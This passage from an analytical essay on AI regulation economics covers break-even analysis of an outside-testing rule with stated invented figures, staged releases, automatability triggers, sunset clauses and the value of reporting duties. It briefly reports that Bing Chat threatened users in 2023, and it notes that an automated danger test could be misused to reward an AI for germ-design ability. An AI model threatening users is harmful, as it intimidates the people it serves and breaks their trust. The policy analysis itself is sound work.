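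Many distant effects also add nothing new to the analysis. If a hospital would pay $1 million to have better software a month sooner, that sum already includes the value of the staff time it expects to save. An analyst who adds the staff time separately counts it twice. More distant effects matter mainly when they reach people who had no say in the purchase.

### Why gains and losses need the same cut-off

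Suppose a rule has twenty small indirect effects, ten good and ten bad, each worth $10 million a year. Leaving out all twenty doesn't change the rule's net benefit, because they cancel. But if an analyst leaves out only the good ones as too speculative, each omission seems harmless, and together they make the rule look $100 million a year worse than it is.

A cut-off can be one-sided without anyone intending it. If an agency counted only effects that somebody has measured, it would include compliance costs in full, because firms can produce invoices for them. It would leave out products that never appeared, which may be the largest loss, and disasters that never happened, even though preventing them is the purpose of the rule. The dispute over side benefits in clean-air rules was partly about this kind of choice.

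Leaving out every indirect effect can give the wrong answer when the indirect losses are much larger than the indirect gains, even though it treats both alike. The analyst should therefore choose which effects to include based on how much they could affect the result, using the same threshold for gains and losses.

### The outside-testing rule in numbers

The hypothetical rule barring developers from releasing a powerful AI model until outsiders have tested it shows how much these choices matter. All the figures in the table are invented.

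| Yearly effect | Kind | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' fees, staff time and repairs | Compliance cost | $0.3 billion |
| Useful AI that people receive late or never | Forgone benefit | $0.9 billion (range $0.2 billion to $3.0 billion) |
| Unrelated faults that testers find and developers fix | Side benefit | $0.2 billion |
| Developers relax their own checks, and attackers switch to other models | Offsetting effect | A quarter of the protection |

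The rule guards against an incident that would kill 10,000 people. At a VSL of $10 million, the loss would be $100 billion. Nobody knows how far the rule lowers the yearly chance of such an incident, so the analyst cannot calculate its benefit. Break-even analysis turns the question round and asks how large the cut in that chance must be for the rule to pay for itself. On direct effects alone, the answer is:

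$0.3 billion ÷ $100 billion = 0.3 percentage points

Including the indirect effects raises the cost and shrinks the protection, because the offset leaves only three quarters of it:

($0.3 billion + $0.9 billion − $0.2 billion) ÷ ($100 billion × 0.75) = 1.3 percentage points

To break even, the rule has to work more than four times as well as the direct effects suggested. The break-even cut is 0.4 points if forgone benefits are at the bottom of their range and 4.1 points if they are at the top.

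A one-sided analysis gives very different answers from the same figures.

| Effects counted | Break-even cut in yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Direct effects and side benefits | 0.1 points |
| Direct effects only | 0.3 points |
| All effects | 1.3 points |
| All effects except side benefits | 1.6 points |

An official who wants the rule and an opponent who doesn't could therefore publish thresholds sixteen times apart without either inventing a number.

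The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest alone.

| Input | Range tried | Break-even cut |
|---|---|---|
| Forgone benefits | $0.2 billion to $3.0 billion | 0.4 to 4.1 points |
| VSL | $21.5 million to $6.6 million, the range HHS uses | 0.6 to 2.0 points |
| Offset | None to half | 1.0 to 2.0 points |
| Compliance costs | Half to double | 1.1 to 1.7 points |
| Side benefits | Double to none | 1.1 to 1.6 points |

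Forgone benefits affect the break-even cut most by a wide margin, and their true range may be wider than assumed. In the earlier example, a rule that keeps every user a month behind forgoes $5 billion a year in benefits, and the break-even cut would be 6.8 points. The death toll also matters a great deal. If an incident is ten times as deadly, the rule needs only a tenth of the cut to break even, but such incidents are presumably rarer.

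If forgone benefits are proportional to the wait, halving the length of the test lowers the break-even cut from 1.3 points to 0.7, while halving the compliance cost lowers it only to 1.1. Making the test faster therefore does more to justify the rule than making it cheaper, and officials drafting the rule would miss this if they looked only at firms' spending.

An official still has to judge whether a cut of 1.3 points is plausible. A rule cannot remove more risk than exists, so if the yearly chance of such an incident is 1 percent without the rule, the rule fails however well it works. At 2 percent, it must remove two thirds of the risk before offsets, and at 10 percent about an eighth. To justify its net cost of $1 billion a year, the rule must prevent, after offsets, one such incident every hundred years on average. People can debate that claim sensibly, although they may not agree.

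### Releasing a product to a few people first

Break-even analysis still requires officials to guess the risk. They can instead design a rule that produces the missing information before much harm is possible. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) works out when this is worthwhile.

The model has one developer, many possible users and two periods. Each user benefits from the product but harms everyone else, and nobody knows at first how large the harm is. In the first period, the developer can release the product to everyone or to a limited group. Releasing it to more people makes it more likely that the developer will learn something about the harm. In the second period, the developer either releases it to everyone or withdraws it.

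Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 million people would each gain $100 from a product. The harm per user has a 60 percent chance of being $20 and a 40 percent chance of being $320, so it averages $140. Releasing the product to everyone at once loses $40 per user on average, or $4 billion. Banning it gains nothing. If a test on 1 million people is enough to reveal the harm, the test has an expected cost of only $40 million. There is a 60 percent chance that the harm proves small, and each of the 100 million users then brings a net gain of $80:

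0.60 × $80 × 100 million = $4.8 billion

The developer withdraws the product if the harm proves large, so a product that should never be released directly to everyone can still be well worth testing.

Guerreiro and colleagues express this trade-off as an information benefit-cost ratio:

ratio = (weight on the second period ÷ weight on the first) × expected gain per user from deciding after the test ÷ expected net harm per user during the test

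With equal weights, the example gives $48 ÷ $40 = 1.2. The ratio then determines how many people should take part in the test:

best test group = κ × (α × ratio × *N* ÷ κ)^(1 ÷ (1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

*N* is the number of possible users, and κ is the smallest group that is certain to reveal something. The number α lies between 0 and 1, and small groups are more informative when it is lower. If α is 0.5 and κ is 1 million, the formula gives a test group of 1 million. If κ were 80 million, the best group would be 45 million, because adding more testers would do more harm than the extra information is worth. When the expected harm is smaller than the users' gain from the start, the best policy is to release the product to everyone without a test.

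Without regulation, a developer that suffers none of the harm releases the product immediately. Economists' usual remedy is a tax equal to the harm, and Guerreiro and colleagues show that it works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. But if the developer puts the chance of the large harm at 10 percent, not 40, it expects a tax bill of $50 per user, charges up to $100 and still releases to everyone. The regulator could charge the tax in advance, using its own estimate of $140. The developer would then run a test, but it would want too many testers because it is too confident that the results will be good. To correct the tax, the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and a developer could pay less by pretending to be worried.

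The regulator can avoid this problem by limiting the number of testers and then using the results to decide whether to approve general release. In the model, this achieves the best possible outcome without anyone knowing the developer's beliefs. It also works when a company could not pay for all the damage it causes, since a developer worth $20 billion would lose no more from a $100 billion bill than from a $20 billion one.

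An earlier version of the model paired testing with limited liability instead of approval. In Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024), Sergio Rebelo compared testing every small change to repeating a clinical trial because an aspirin pill had changed colour. If exempting products that differ little from existing ones reduced the forgone benefits of the outside-testing rule from $0.9 billion to $0.3 billion without weakening the protection, the break-even cut would fall from 1.3 points to 0.5.

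Companies sometimes limit a release voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to a restricted group through Project Glasswing, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite this as the kind of test their model predicts. Financial regulators also use limited releases. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms try out products on limited numbers of customers, in 2015, and more than fifty regulators have since copied the idea.

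Guerreiro and colleagues' model has serious limits for a rule against disasters, because a small trial reveals common harms, such as bad advice, much better than rare ones. If an incident has a 1 percent chance of happening in a year of general use, and the chance is proportional to users and time, a one-month trial with 1 percent of users would have about one chance in 120,000 of showing it. For rare dangers, officials need experts who try to make the AI system do harm, a method called red-teaming. Guerreiro and colleagues mention red-teaming but model only the trial with users.

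They also measure social welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that exaggerates the danger would withdraw good products, and this would be the best outcome by the model's measure. When nobody can reverse a release, the test loses its value, and the best policy is to allow only products whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm. A developer that plans to publish an AI model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it) can often avoid this by first offering the model through its own servers, where the developer can still switch it off.

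### Rules that begin when AI can do the compliance work

A government can also pass a rule now and delay its start until obeying it becomes cheap. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, propose this for AI rules because future AI systems should be able to do much of the compliance work, such as testing other models, watching for security incidents, writing reports and answering regulators' questions. The two generally take opposite sides on how strictly to regulate AI, and they offer the idea as a way to soften that disagreement.

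Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, the weights of any model that cost more than $10 million in computing power to train and would make it much easier for an amateur to engineer a dangerous germ. Human experts now do much of the work of testing for this ability, which a large company can afford and a small one may not. An "automatability trigger" would bring the law into force one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed which:

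- wrongly flagged at most 1 percent of harmless models and missed at most 1 percent of dangerous ones
- cost no more than $10,000 per model and was available to every firm on fair terms
- produced a summary that people could check

The trigger limits what each firm pays, whereas the usual threshold based on computing power only ensures that the firms paying are rich. The trigger also gives companies a reason to build the test, since they would know that a market for it was coming.

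A test with a 1 percent error rate can still produce many false alarms when few models are dangerous. Suppose officials check 1,000 models and ten are dangerous. The test would catch nearly all ten, but it would also flag about ten of the 990 harmless ones, so about half of the flagged models would be false alarms. O'Keefe and Frazier also point out the countervailing risk that someone could use the automated test to train an AI to design germs, by rewarding it whenever its danger score rose.

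The trigger addresses only part of the cost. O'Keefe and Frazier note that AI cannot do work that requires a person or physical security, and cannot shorten a waiting period written into law. In the outside-testing example, reducing compliance costs to a tenth lowers the break-even cut only from 1.3 points to 1.0, because most of the cost comes from the delay. If automation also made the test ten times faster, and forgone benefits fell in proportion to $0.09 billion, the side benefits would exceed all the costs. The rule would then be worthwhile even if it prevented no incident. A trigger for a testing rule should therefore specify how long the test takes as well as its price.

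O'Keefe and Frazier concede that a trigger could also start a rule too late, if AI becomes dangerous before it becomes good at compliance. The gap could be long, because causing harm takes different skills from measuring it reliably. A trigger is safest for a rule against frequent, moderate harms, where a late start does limited damage. For a rule against disasters, a legislature could add a fixed date when the duties begin even if no cheap test exists.

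### Review dates and sunset clauses

Officials can also adopt a rule while its effects are uncertain and plan to reconsider it. A review clause requires an agency to reassess the rule by a set date, while a sunset clause ends the rule on that date unless somebody renews it. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on powerful AI models that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have allowed a narrower kind of revision. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. O'Keefe and Frazier note that a state agency could have changed the calculation threshold starting in 2027, while the dollar threshold would have risen only with inflation.

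The outside-testing example shows what a review could be worth. Suppose officials' best guess is that the rule cuts the yearly chance of the incident by 2 percentage points before offsets, which makes the protection worth $1.5 billion a year. They don't know the forgone benefits, but they assign invented probabilities to three possibilities.

| Forgone benefits per year | Chance | Net gain from the rule per year |
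|---|---|---|
| $0.2 billion | 20 percent | +$1.2 billion |
| $0.9 billion | 60 percent | +$0.5 billion |
| $3.0 billion | 20 percent | −$1.6 billion |

The rule's average gain is $0.22 billion a year, so it is worth adopting. If officials knew the true figure, they would drop the rule in the worst case, and the average gain would rise to $0.54 billion a year. The table compares their options over ten years, before discounting, assuming they learn the true figure after two years.

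| What officials do | Expected net gain |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule and never review it | $2.2 billion |
| Adopt it, and repeal it after two years if forgone benefits prove high | $4.8 billion |
| The same, but a bad rule survives its review half the time | $3.5 billion |
| Study the question for two years, then adopt the rule unless forgone benefits are high | $4.3 billion |
| Wait two years, learn nothing, then adopt the rule | $1.8 billion |

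Acting first and reviewing later is best if officials will repeal a bad rule. Studying first is better if the chance that a bad rule survives exceeds about 17 percent and officials can learn as much without the rule in force. Rules often survive, and firms that have already paid to comply may want to keep a rule that makes entry harder for new competitors.

Real options analysis puts a figure on option value. OMB's draft Circular suggested it for cases such as endangered species. *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* (2023), a comment on the draft from the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, recommended that agencies use it widely and consider how easily they could revoke a rule, how uncertain its effects were, and what they would gain by postponing it. That is sound advice, provided that agencies also count the option value of holding back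 a model that nobody could recall once it was released.

A sunset clause can end good rules as well as bad ones. In the example, if nobody acts on the review date, a sunset clause gives up an expected $0.54 billion a year from the cases where the rule works. A review clause, under which the rule continues by default, loses an expected $0.32 billion a year from the case where it doesn't. The review clause is better on these figures, but a sunset clause would be better if the rule were likely enough to fail. A sunset date also lets developers hold back a risky product until the rule lapses, which would be an offsetting effect.

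### What a reporting duty is worth

Reviews depend on the available evidence, so a duty to report can be valuable even if it prevents nothing directly. Economists measure this as the value of information, which is how much better a decision will be, on average, with the information than without it. In the example, learning the forgone benefits raises the average gain from $0.22 billion to $0.54 billion, so the information is worth up to $320 million a year. A reporting system that cost $20 million a year would break even with a one-in-sixteen chance of settling the question.

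Information that cannot change a decision has no value by this measure. If compliance might cost between $0.2 billion and $0.4 billion a year, the rule has a positive expected gain at both ends of the range, so a more precise figure would not help officials choose. Yet governments have estimated compliance spending more carefully than any other effect of AI rules, because it is the easiest to measure.

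Better evidence about the danger would be worth more. Suppose the rule is equally likely to cut the yearly chance of the incident by 0.5 points or by 3.5 points. It loses about $0.9 billion a year in the first case and gains about $1.3 billion in the second. Knowing which is true would be worth about $450 million a year. The incident is rare and reports of near misses provide only indirect evidence, but even a one-in-ten chance of settling the question would be worth $45 million a year.

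Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, call for a standardised and independently verified system to track the harms of AI. Without standard definitions, each company would decide for itself what counts as an incident, and officials could not compare developers or years. A system that tracks only harms would miss forgone benefits, but officials could fill part of that gap cheaply by recording when each model was ready, entered testing and reached the public. These records would also show how long tests take and whether any products were dropped before release.

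### The cost of waiting for evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that if governments wait for better evidence before regulating, as opponents of early regulation often urge, that evidence may never appear. Developers hold much of it and have little reason to publish it. In 2023, users found that Bing Chat, Microsoft's AI search assistant, sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining how it arose.

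They argue that the available evidence is also skewed towards some dangers. An insulting answer is easier to measure in a laboratory than a slow change in society. A disaster leaves no evidence before it happens, and a good safety record can be falsely reassuring. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Technology companies also fund much AI research and employ many of the people who do it.

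Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with earlier campaigns against regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic measures. The comparison shows that people can use uncertainty as an excuse, but not that they are doing so now. The evidence against tobacco was already strong by 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence of an AI catastrophe. The comparison also includes only cases in which the doubters were wrong, and leaves out alarms that proved false.

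Casper and colleagues want governments to start modestly, with rules that help people identify and study the risks. They list fifteen goals for such rules and found that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do much more towards them. The seventeen researchers they criticise asked, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". A duty to report commits a government to little, so both groups could support one.

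They would still disagree about rules that hold products back, such as outside testing. In the example, waiting two years and learning nothing lowers the expected gain over ten years from $2.2 billion to $1.8 billion. It also carries about a 3 percent chance of an incident that kills 10,000 people and that the rule would have prevented. Waiting two years and learning how large the forgone benefits are raises the expected gain to $4.3 billion. A government that decides to wait therefore needs a way to learn in the meantime, such as a reporting duty, which can start at once.
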